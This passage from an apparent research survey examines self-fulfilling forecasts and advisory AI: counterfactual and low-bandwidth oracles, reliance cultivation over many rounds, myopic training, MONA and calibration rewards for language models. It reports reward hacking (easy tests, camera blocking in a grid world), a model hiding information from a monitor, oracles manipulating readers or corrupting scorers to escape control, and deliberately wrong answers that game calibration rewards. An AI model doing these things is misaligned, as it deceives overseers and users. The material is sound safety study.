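2. A random draw, which the oracle can neither predict nor influence, decides whether to erase the answer. Erasures are rare, perhaps one in a hundred.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do people read the answer.
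4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the value of F and pays the oracle a proper score, S(F, o).

The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle can raise its expected reward only by raising its expected score during erasures. Nobody reads the answer then, so it can't change F, and a proper score is highest for an honest forecast. If F is a number and the score is −(F − o)², the best answer is the average value of F given an erasure.

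Suppose the chance of a bank run is 8 per cent when the newspaper publishes nothing. An advisor scored on its published forecasts does best by announcing that a run is certain. During an erasure, nobody reads that announcement, so the chance stays at 8 per cent and the announcement's average quadratic score is 0.16 − 1 = −0.84. An advisor scored only during erasures therefore reports 8 per cent, which scores 0.85 on average.

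When the newspaper publishes this forecast, the chance of a run becomes

0.08 − 1.5 × (−0.02) × (−0.52) × (−0.82) ≈ 0.093.

The published forecast is wrong by 1.3 percentage points, but the oracle gained nothing from the error.

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the scheme for a much more capable system. They assume that some answer would persuade people to release the system from its controls, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. A persuasive message has no effect during an erasure, and at any other time the reward is zero. But the automatic scorer must be secure, because an answer written to corrupt the scoring software would take effect during an erasure, when nobody is reading.

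### Which path each mode cuts

A causal influence diagram shows a system's decision, the things the decision affects and the system's reward, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proves that a system making a single decision can gain from influencing some part of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward.

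In a question-answering system, the answer affects the reward in two ways. It does so directly, because the scorer compares the answer with what happened. It can also do so indirectly, when people read the answer and change what happens, as when a forecast causes a bank run. The counterfactual oracle always blocks the indirect effect, because it scores only the answers nobody reads.

| | Arrow from answer to world | Arrow from world to reward |
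|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy score | Present | Present |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Present | Cut |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer erased | Cut | Present |

The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it can't increase its reward by using the answer to influence events. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents both cases in one diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other.

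These conclusions hold only if the diagram includes every arrow. Several objections to the counterfactual oracle concern arrows the diagram omits, such as one from today's answer to tomorrow's question.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. During an erasure, when nobody read the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When people did read it, a company earned 70 per cent of the profit it would have made during an erasure, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after the network forecast 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

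The network learned only from cases where its forecast was erased, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed too low by 30 per cent of the original profit, an average squared error of about 19. The experiment confirms that the scheme teaches a network to predict what happens when nobody reads its forecast. It doesn't test whether a capable system would refrain from manipulating people, since this network could only output a number.

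### Limiting the answers instead

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a short list of possible answers. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". A single word is unlikely to persuade anyone to release the system, but it can still steer events. In the bank example, a forecaster that could answer only 0 or 1 would still do best by announcing a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the design for questions whose best answer stays the same after the oracle gives it.

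The low-bandwidth oracle can handle some questions whose answers can't be scored automatically. A foundation could ask which research project on a list is the most promising, fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. People can judge the two projects however they like. The oracle can't send them a persuasive report, although judges who know which project it chose may still favour that one.

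Asking several oracles for parts of an answer can undo the protection. Suppose a list of 32 answers is safe but a question has 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could each supply half the answer by choosing from 32 options, but two harmless halves might combine into a harmful message. The operators would have to check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

Armstrong later compared four oracle designs in a simulation. Each repeatedly forecast a number between −5 and 5, and the published forecast affected the outcome. Forecasts of −2 and 4 were fixed points. A tiny range around 2.5, where the error was always zero, represented answers that hack the scoring system or trick people.

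| Design | Forecast it settled on | Average squared error when published |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 4 in 69% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth, 11 whole numbers | −2 or −3, each in about half the runs | 1 |
| High-bandwidth, 101 values in steps of 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, one answer in ten erased | 1 | 2 |

The first oracle forecast the average of past outcomes, much like the newspaper that kept retraining its system. It often settled at 4, where the forecast was right on average but outcomes varied widely. The high-bandwidth oracle had the lowest error because it found the cheating answer. The counterfactual oracle gained nothing from that answer, because publishing 2.5 has no effect when an erasure replaces the forecast with 0.

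The last error in the table is a new calculation from the simulation's formulas. Outcomes averaged 1 during erasures, but publishing a forecast of 1 raises the average to 2. Random variation accounts for the rest of the error. The simulation illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because Armstrong put the cheating answer between two whole numbers, where the low-bandwidth oracle couldn't choose it.

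### An answer about a world without the advice

Suppose an electricity company asks for the chance of a major power cut this winter. If nobody reads the forecast, the chance is 80 per cent. If the company reads a forecast above 60 per cent, it orders extra generators, which reduce the chance to 20 per cent.

As with the outbreak forecast, no published figure can be correct. An advisor rewarded for accuracy reports exactly 60 per cent, and the company orders no generators. The advisor chooses that figure for the same reason as the predictor in the intensive care example. The counterfactual oracle reports 80 per cent, the company orders the generators, and the lights stay on in four winters out of five.

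The oracle's answer is useful as a warning because it describes what will happen if nobody acts on it. It also suits questions about things no reader can affect, such as tomorrow's weather.

The answer misleads people who want to know what will happen now that the company has read it. A hospital that cancels its winter operations because of the 80 per cent forecast is preparing for a risk that has already fallen to 20 per cent. Heitzig objects that the assumption that nobody will read the answer is false as soon as someone does, and that anyone who asks the question already intends to read the answer.

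The company could also misjudge the oracle by checking its published forecasts, because only the erased ones provide a fair test. When a published forecast gave an 80 per cent chance of a power cut, one would follow only 20 per cent of the time. If the company retrained the oracle on those winters, the oracle would learn to forecast 20 per cent, and the company would stop ordering generators.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggests comparing the oracle's forecast with the one it would make if it didn't assume its answer would be erased. A large difference means that the answer could be manipulative. But the second forecast must remain correct after publication, so the oracle again has to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. For the bank, this second forecast could be 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, which differ from the unread forecast by 2 to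 82 percentage points.

A principal choosing between options needs to know what would happen under each one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment during an erasure. The company that had to hire one of two developers could meet that condition by tossing a coin to choose between them during every erasure, then scoring the forecast for the developer it hires. The forecasts can't influence the coin, so the oracle has no reason to misreport either developer's chances, and the company can follow the advice the rest of the time. As with Chen and colleagues' random decisions, the company must be willing to hire the worse developer occasionally.

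### When people can still read other forecasts

Suppose ten newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle and make separate random draws. When one paper withholds its forecast, depositors can still read the other nine. Each oracle therefore learns the chance of a run given the other papers' forecasts. If depositors react to those nine as they would to a single forecast, the oracles' forecasts will move from 0.08 to 0.093, then to 0.097, and settle at 0.1. If the chance of a run without any forecasts were 0.7, they would settle at 0.9.

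*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, describes the same problem with two AI companies whose oracles forecast semiconductor prices. No single oracle has to steer, because together they repeat the retraining process, which can end at a harmful fixed point.

A single oracle has the same problem if people reword the question and ask again after an answer is erased. The second answer then influences the event used to score the first. Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule is that once an answer is erased, nobody may ask another oracle the same question.

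The newspapers could share one random draw, so that all their forecasts are hidden together. With separate draws at 1 per cent, even two papers would both hide their forecasts on only one question in 10,000, while a shared draw would hide them on one in 100. But competitors would have to cooperate, and the draw wouldn't cover human forecasters or other prediction software. Rubi and Johannes also consider an oracle that predicts what would happen in a world where nobody can build oracles. Such a world might be too different from ours for some forecasts to be useful, and there are no real outcomes from it to use for training.

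### Lost answers and scarce data

With an erasure rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 questions provide only 100 scored answers, and each can be scored only once its outcome is known. A higher rate provides more data but hides more answers. Hiding answers does the most harm when they are urgent warnings. Even at 1 per cent, the electricity company would get no warning in one dangerous winter out of a hundred.

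Developers can reduce the need for erasures by first training the system on past events, then using erasures to correct it as circumstances change. They should also skip training on the answers people read. If the training method treats the automatic zeros as judgements of those answers, the system may learn nothing useful from them.

### A missing answer is also news

Depositors who expect a daily forecast may fear a run when the newspaper leaves the space blank. The oracle would then learn the chance of a run when a missing forecast has made depositors suspicious, which could be well above 8 per cent. Rubi and Johannes point out that people may also look for another source.

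They suggest replacing the missing answer with one from a simpler system that always gives the same probabilities. The newspaper would still print a forecast, and the oracle would predict what happens after people read the substitute. The oracle's forecast depends heavily on which substitute is used. With the bank-run function, the oracle would forecast 8.5 per cent if the newspaper printed 5 per cent during erasures, and 47.6 per cent if it printed 50 per cent. The operators must therefore choose the substitute themselves, and readers must react to it as they would to a real forecast.

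### A system that cares about later questions

The oracle has no reason to manipulate people only if it tries to maximize its score on the current question alone. Suppose it also counts its score on the next one. Misstating a probability by 0.1 lowers its score by 0.02 if an erasure occurs today. If no erasure occurs, people read the false answer and ask an easier question tomorrow, on which the oracle can score 0.05 more if an erasure occurs then. With a 1 per cent chance of erasure each day, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 and the expected gain is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0005, so lying raises the oracle's expected total score.

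Armstrong and O'Rourke require each question to be a separate episode, with a reward that depends on nothing that happens afterwards. Shutting the system down after each answer doesn't by itself make it indifferent to the scores of its later copies. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that training will produce systems that consider only the current question, especially when answers in training don't affect later questions. But they write that developers had no way to guarantee this or test for it.

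### Reasoning that training did not test

As Rubi and Johannes emphasise, systems that reason differently can give the same answers in training and different answers later. Erasures penalize a system that gives self-fulfilling answers whenever it can, because those answers fail when nobody reads them. But erasures don't test how the system will answer if it can tell that no erasure is possible. Operators might create this situation in an emergency by switching erasures off because they need the answer. To keep the protection, they would have to accept some chance of losing even their most important warnings.

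Scoring only unread answers can also fail if a system treats its own answer as evidence of what its copies will answer. Suppose the newspapers all use copies of one oracle but erase forecasts separately. An oracle can't affect depositors through an erased forecast, but its copies can still affect them. If it expects the copies to reason as it does, it can predict that a run is certain, expect them to do the same, and score well when the run happens. Similar reasoning between copies undermined competing predictors' incentive to be honest. Erasing all the copies' forecasts together would stop this on a single question, but not when copies influence one another's questions at different times. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce systems that consider only the direct effects of their own answers, but they know of no way to ensure this.

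### Erasing the answer only in a model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a version of the oracle that never hides an answer. It learns from experience how the world responds to what appears on its screen. It then builds a model of a world where the screen stays blank, works out which answer would best predict events there, and displays that answer in the real world. Holtman calls this counterfactual planning because the system chooses its action by planning in a world that is deliberately different from the real one.

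People still get every warning, but the system has to predict how they would respond to a blank screen without having observed one. Holtman partly solves this by using occasions when the screen showed the answer to an unrelated question. For example, depositors' behavior on a day when the newspaper forecasts only the weather gives some evidence of how they behave without a bank forecast.

The real erasures in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design supply the missing observations, and Holtman describes them as a kind of exploration. Without them, a mistake in the model could persist, because nobody would observe what happens when the screen is blank. Other forecasts are also a problem for Holtman's design, because people in the model may consult a second oracle when the first shows nothing.

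### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a proposal for a powerful predictor that has no goals. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how it could supervise other AI systems by forecasting the consequences of their proposed actions, such as installing a software patch. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, acknowledges that even a system that only makes predictions could in effect choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

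Heitzig reports that other papers on Scientist AI suggest asking only counterfactual questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, allows questions about what will happen after people read the answer. In its design, the Predictor estimates probabilities and a separate Scaffold selects which forecast to publish.

The Predictor's training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it can't favour a version of the Predictor because of what its answers caused in the world. This rules out rewarding the Predictor for good results and choosing between saved versions by their errors after deployment, as a newspaper would if it kept the version with the best live score. According to Heitzig, the training also treats a published forecast as set from outside, so the Predictor doesn't have to find a fixed point itself.

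*Safety from Honesty* also considers whether a Predictor could develop goals by accident or pass through a dangerous stage during training. Removing the reward for steering doesn't settle either question, just as erasure doesn't determine how an oracle reasons.

When several forecasts would remain correct after publication, the Scaffold chooses between them by criteria that its designers write down and outsiders can audit. An accuracy score would leave that choice to the advisor. Heitzig suggests a lower predicted chance of harm as one criterion. For the bank, this would favour a forecast of 10 per cent over 60 or 90 per cent. The counterfactual oracle's forecast of 8 per cent leads to almost the same chance of a run, but the Scaffold's forecast remains correct after people read it.

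When no forecast would remain correct, the Scaffold can choose one with approximately the smallest gap between the forecast and the resulting chance. For the power cut, the smallest gap is 20 percentage points, at a forecast of 60 per cent. At that forecast, the company would order no generators, as it did under the ordinary accuracy score. A forecast of 80 per cent has a gap of 60 points but prevents most of the power cuts, so the Scaffold would publish it only if its criteria ranked avoiding harm above accuracy.

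## Advice over many rounds, when today's answer changes tomorrow's listener

Someone who starts asking an AI system for driving directions will probably check the first few routes. The routes are usually right, so the driver stops checking, and after a year they can no longer find the way alone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses this example to explain how a system that only gives advice can gradually gain influence, even though the driver is free to ignore any single answer. Most of the schemes discussed so far reward one forecast or recommendation at a time. Over many rounds, an advisor may also earn more reward by changing how the person responds to later advice.

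### How reliance grows

In Oberman's model, ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the advice says with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Let T₀ be the chances of each possible next situation if the person acts alone, and D(m) the chances if the person follows message m. The actual chances are

(1 − ε)T₀ + εD(m).

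Reliance changes from one round to the next:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(m)(1 − ε).

Here δ is the fraction of reliance that fades each round, and η(m) measures how strongly a message builds reliance, for example by flattering the person. If current reliance ε is 0.2, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, reliance rises to 0.19 + 0.08 = 0.27. If the message builds no reliance, reliance falls to 0.19.

The advisor's reward in this model is the user's approval of each message, not a score for accuracy or a share of the result. The advisor can send a plain helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a "cultivating" message, which builds reliance but is slightly less useful and so gets c less approval. A user who relies on the advisor questions it less and rates the same answer higher, which adds αε to its approval in every round.

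A cultivating message is therefore an investment. It costs c now and adds αη(1 − ε) to approval in each later round, if reliance doesn't fade. Whether this pays depends on the advisor's patience, γ, which is the value today of one unit of reward in the next round. Oberman proves that the advisor never needs to cultivate if γ is at or below

c/(αη + c(1 − δ)).

### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

In Oberman's example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade during a session, so the threshold is about 0.909. The advisor's patience is 0.95. Reliance resets to zero after each session.

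A cultivating message in the first of 15 rounds costs 0.1 and raises approval by 0.01 in each of the other 14. With later rewards discounted, the gain is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097.

This is less than 0.1, so the advisor answers helpfully in every round. A sixteenth round raises the gain to 0.102, which makes it worthwhile to use the first message for cultivating. A second cultivating message would have one round fewer to produce a gain, which is too few, so the advisor sends just one. The table applies the same formulas to longer relationships.

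| Length of session | Cultivating messages | Reliance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 1% |
| 50 rounds | 27 | 24% |
| No reset | 64 | 47% |

The sixteenth round alone does little harm, but from then on longer sessions give the advisor reason to build more reliance. With a patience of 0.99 and no reset, reliance would reach about 90 per cent. Fading weakens this incentive. If 5 per cent of reliance faded each round, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, so the advisor with a patience of 0.95 would never cultivate.

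### Which safeguards limit the loss

A developer might certify before release that people follow very little of the advice, and then check that no single message has too much influence. Oberman shows that every message passes this check. If a person follows the advice only a fraction ε of the time, a message can change the chances of what happens next by at most ε. This remains true as ε grows, so messages still pass after reliance has risen above the certified figure. No limit calculated only from the reliance measured at release, ignoring the advisor's patience, can rule out an almost complete loss of control.

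An outside cap on ε does limit part of the loss. A hospital, for instance, could require doctors to decide most cases without seeing the advice. Oberman measures the value the person can guarantee whatever the advisor says. If each round is worth between 0 and 1, the cap limits the fall in this value to the cap divided by (1 − γ)². With a patience γ of 0.95, all future rounds together are worth at most 20. A cap of 1 per cent limits the loss to 4, but a cap of 5 per cent allows the loss of all 20. These are worst cases. In the example, where each round is a separate choice, a cap of 1 per cent limits the loss to 0.2.

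The cap leaves the advisor with an incentive to build reliance up to the permitted level. Resetting often enough removes that incentive, as in the 15-round session, but doesn't limit how much influence an advisor could gain if it cultivated reliance anyway. To choose when to reset, the developer also has to know how quickly reliance builds. If each cultivating message had ten times the effect (η = 0.1), the advisor would start cultivating in sessions as short as three rounds.

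Neither safeguard reverses harm that has already happened. Suppose the advisor keeps recommending a step that would leave the person permanently worse off, and a cap holds reliance at 1 per cent in each round. The person has a 1 per cent chance of having taken the step after one round and a 63 per cent chance after 100. Both safeguards also restrict good advice, since a cap limits helpful influence and a reset erases what the system has learned about the person.

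Oberman calls the equation for reliance "deliberately a caricature". It reduces trust to one number, although a driver might trust a system about roads and ignore it about money. In the equation, reliance grows with the type of message, whether or not the advice was good. The person either obeys or ignores the advice, and never uses it to form a new plan, as a driver might after guessing from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. The person's wishes and unaided skills also stay fixed. If skills decline with disuse, a reset won't restore them, so the driver may still be unable to find the way. The threshold of 16 rounds comes from chosen parameters and is not an estimate for any real system.

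### What carries over to accuracy and outcome pay

An advisor can benefit from building a person's reliance on it whenever its reward rises with that reliance. An accuracy score rises with reliance when the advisor predicts something the person decides. Suppose a user has a 0.7 chance of buying a product without advice. If the advisor recommends the product and the user follows half of all advice, the chance rises to 0.85, and the expected quadratic score of an honest forecast rises from 0.58 to 0.745.

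An advisor rewarded with a share of the result also gains from reliance if its advice is better than the person's own judgement. For example, if the person's own choices are worth 0.5 on average, the advisor's recommendations are worth 0.6, and the person follows them with probability ε, the average result is 0.5 + 0.1ε. But the advisor and the person gain and lose in proportion to each other. If they are equally patient, the advisor will sacrifice today's result to build reliance only when this raises the person's total result over time.

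This advantage over approval disappears if the person rates the result and becomes more generous as they rely more on the advisor. Giving the advisor a share of the result also doesn't protect the person's control. In one of Oberman's cases, an advisor always recommends what the person would have done anyway. Results are as good as before, but someone who has come to rely on the advice would be exposed if the advisor changed.

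### Making only the present round count

An advisor with no interest in later rounds wouldn't give up 0.1 today for approval tomorrow. Developers can try to create such an advisor through myopic, or short-sighted, training, which sets γ to zero so that each action is rewarded only for its immediate result. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this works in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs, as when a news service's recommendations change what readers like.

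In the first test, a program predicted two numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. If it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. The program could therefore make a worse prediction now to make the next round easier. Ordinary training didn't teach it to do this.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the programs often learned to make the false prediction. The reward was the same, but selection favoured copies whose earlier predictions had made their later questions easier.

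The second test was a prisoner's dilemma in which a program played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current reward by 0.5 and raised the next round's by 1, so a short-sighted program should always have defected. Again, programs trained without selection passed and those in large populations often failed. They failed even when selection took place after every round, because a copy that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

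The failure also occurred without selection between copies. Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward for each action from experience, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, even with γ set to zero. The program usually repeated its last move, so cooperation mostly earned 0 and defection mostly earned −0.5. It therefore learned to rate cooperation at least as highly as defection, without planning for the next round.

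Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. The simulation made readers more interested in whatever topic the system showed them, and made those who liked the recommendations use it more. The researchers trained 20 copies of the recommender, selected the most accurate every ten steps, and compared 20 trials run this way with 20 that used no selection.

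Selection made the recommender more accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and one type usually dominated after a few hundred steps. At the same level of accuracy, selection caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. The simulation shows that choosing advisors by accuracy can increase their influence on readers, but it doesn't show how easily real readers change.

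The researchers tried to fix this by rotating the copies between separate environments, so that another copy would benefit from each investment. This "context swapping" removed most of the problem in the two simple tests, although with ten copies and selection after every round, programs still cooperated as much as 20 per cent of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

### Scoring as if the listener had not changed

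Another approach lets the advisor plan ahead but doesn't reward it for changing the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" parts, such as a user's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. The developer calculates the reward as if the delicate parts had developed as they would under some default action. The system can still increase its reward in other ways, such as by giving better service.

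In their example, a robot must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. The robot can clear it by pushing the person into a river, and ordinary training teaches it to do so. Under the path-specific objective, the robot evaluates each route as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short route.

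The same method would remove the incentive in the 16-round example. The developer would calculate approval using the reliance the person would have had if the advisor had always answered helpfully. Both kinds of message would then receive the same bonus for reliance, and the cultivating message would lose 0.1 no matter how patient the advisor was.

To do this, the developer must estimate how the person would have changed under different advice. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy or, more roughly, assuming the person stays the same. Beyond a single step, the developer generally can't measure the required effects by experiment without further assumptions. This method therefore depends on a model of what would have happened, unlike a counterfactual oracle's erasures.

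The method is also safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that a system is unlikely to damage it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the news simulation by selecting recommenders according to how they would have scored if readers' interests had developed under a default. Interests still changed, but more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations had some effect, and accurate ones had more because they kept showing the same topics. Context swapping slowed the change at first but led to more change in the end.

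### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A purely short-sighted advisor may ignore steps that help only later, such as asking a question before making a recommendation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for each step based on how useful an overseer thinks it will be. The overseer judges the step without seeing what it leads to. The system can then learn to prepare for later rounds, but only in ways the overseer expects to help.

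In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, and the second on how many of them the program passed. Ordinary training, which also credited the first step with the second reward, taught the model to write correct but very easy tests. The model earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With a method called MONA, which gave each step only its own reward, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. In another experiment, ordinary training taught a model to hide information from a monitor, and MONA did not.

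The overseer's judgement must not depend on the actual outcome. When the researchers instead rewarded a step according to what a fixed copy of the model did with it, the model learned to influence the copy, and the gaming returned. Outcome-based rewards therefore undo the protection, because they reward the first step for the final result.

MONA also leaves the advisor with an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. It doesn't stop an advisor trained on user ratings from learning manipulation that earns approval immediately, such as flattery. Oberman's advisor, when impatient, avoids cultivation only because cultivating messages lose approval at first. If users liked those messages at least as much as plain answers, even an advisor that ignored the future would have no reason to avoid them.

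MONA also limits a system's ability, because the system can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

The quality of the overseer's judgement matters too. Heath (2026) examined this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using a small grid world from the original study. The program is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with a box and collect the reward twice. In the original study's data, ordinary training produced this cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases. MONA with an ideal overseer produced none, and the program did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

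Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a model trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run, the program never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and may not have learned enough to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether a learned overseer would prevent cheating by a well-trained program.

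## Language models trained on forecasting scores, outcomes and user ratings

Developers usually reward a language model through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a formula or a judge scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Researchers have used this method to reward models for accurate forecasts, good results and users' approval, so we can compare the theory of these rewards with how the trained models behave.

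### Forecasts of events that have already happened

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions whose answers were already known. Each question came with news headlines from before a chosen date. The model gave a probability p and received a reward of −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The squared error (p − y)² is the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

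The final version also trained on 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. The table gives results for 1,265 later questions. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the forecasts into ten groups and averaged the gap between each group's forecasts and the share of its events that happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
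|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved both measures, and the small model overtook o1, a much larger one, but the market price remained well ahead.

A training method can also make a proper score improper. GRPO, a common method, compares several forecasts for the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. When trained with this division, the model put 39.3 per cent of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9 per cent when trained without it. The model trained with the division gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference.

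Suppose an event has a 0.9 chance and the model tries forecasts of 0.9 and 1. The honest forecast has an average Brier score of 0.09 and the certain one 0.10. Lower is better, so training should favour the honest forecast. But with two forecasts, dividing by the spread gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between them. The certain forecast is better nine times in ten, so training favours it instead. The division has made the heavy penalty in the tenth case, which made the score proper, the same size as each of the small gains.

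In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for its own evidence during training. They used more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and excluded search results published after each question's cutoff date. On 265 test questions, their model's Brier score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 per cent of the cost. The difference in scores is tiny, and if the scale is the same as in Turtel and colleagues' study, always answering 0.5 would have beaten both models. The result is therefore stronger evidence that training can make forecasts cheaper than it is that training makes them good.

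A single outcome is a noisy guide to an event's probability, since an event with a 0.7 chance still fails to happen three times in ten. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) therefore uses market prices as approximate true probabilities where it doesn't use outcomes. A model rewarded for matching prices learns from a steadier signal, but it also learns the market's mistakes. If traders could read its forecasts, it could raise its score by moving the price toward them, which is easier than changing the event.

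### What changes when people read the forecasts

A forecast made today can't change an event that happened last year. In the notation for performative predictions, f(p) is the same for every p, so the model can't raise its score by making the event more predictable. Training on resolved questions therefore rewards accuracy without directly rewarding the model for steering events.

This changes if developers keep training the model after people start reading its forecasts. If the newspaper publishes every forecast of a bank run and training rewards each forecast according to what happens, announcing that a run is certain earns the highest reward, as in the earlier example. Training will favour that announcement once the model has tried it often enough.

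Developers could instead save the outcomes and train a new model to predict them. This removes the direct reward for steering, but repeating the process amounts to the newspaper's retraining, which can settle at a harmful fixed point.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on a live stream of questions, with rewards based on what happens later. The outcomes are unknown when the model makes its forecasts, so the forecasts could in principle influence them. This can't happen if the developer keeps every forecast private until the event is over and the model has no other way to act on the world. The setup would then work like a counterfactual oracle whose answers are all erased.

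### When the model controls what it forecasts

A model that states its confidence in its own answer is forecasting an event it controls, because it can choose to answer wrongly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies how to reward such a model. If the reward is the Brier score alone, a model that is 40 per cent sure of its best answer has an expected reward of −0.24 when it gives that answer and reports 40 per cent confidence. It can get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting no confidence.

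Damani and colleagues add 1 to the model's Brier score when its answer is correct. This gives the asymmetric score that Othman and Sandholm designed for choosing between two developers, except that the model chooses an answer instead of a developer. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly.

The table shows the expected reward for an honest answer when the model is 40 per cent sure. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under every scheme.

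| Reward | Honest answer, 40 per cent sure |
|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.24 |
| Logarithmic score alone | −0.67 |
| 1 for a correct answer, plus the logarithmic score | −0.27 |
| 1 for a correct answer, plus twice the Brier score | −0.08 |
| 1 for a correct answer, plus the Brier score | 0.16 |

With the logarithmic score and a bonus of 1, the model earns a higher expected reward by answering wrongly whenever it is less than about 65 per cent sure. A larger bonus lowers this threshold, but no finite bonus removes the problem, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

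Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards never encourage a model to make its answer less likely to be right. Under a proper score, a small increase in the chance of being right raises the expected reward in proportion to the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer at the model's stated confidence. That difference is smallest at zero confidence, so a proper score is safe if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one there. If a right answer earns a bonus of 1 and k times the Brier score is subtracted from the reward, the difference at zero confidence is 1 − k, so k must not exceed 1.

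Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, every safe reward is a weighted combination of quizzes that penalise errors differently. In a quiz where a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, answering raises your expected score only when you are more than 75 per cent sure. The threshold is different for other penalties.

Damani and colleagues used their reward to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure, then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

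| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same reward plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier score to the reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the researchers asked the model trained only for correctness to discuss its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

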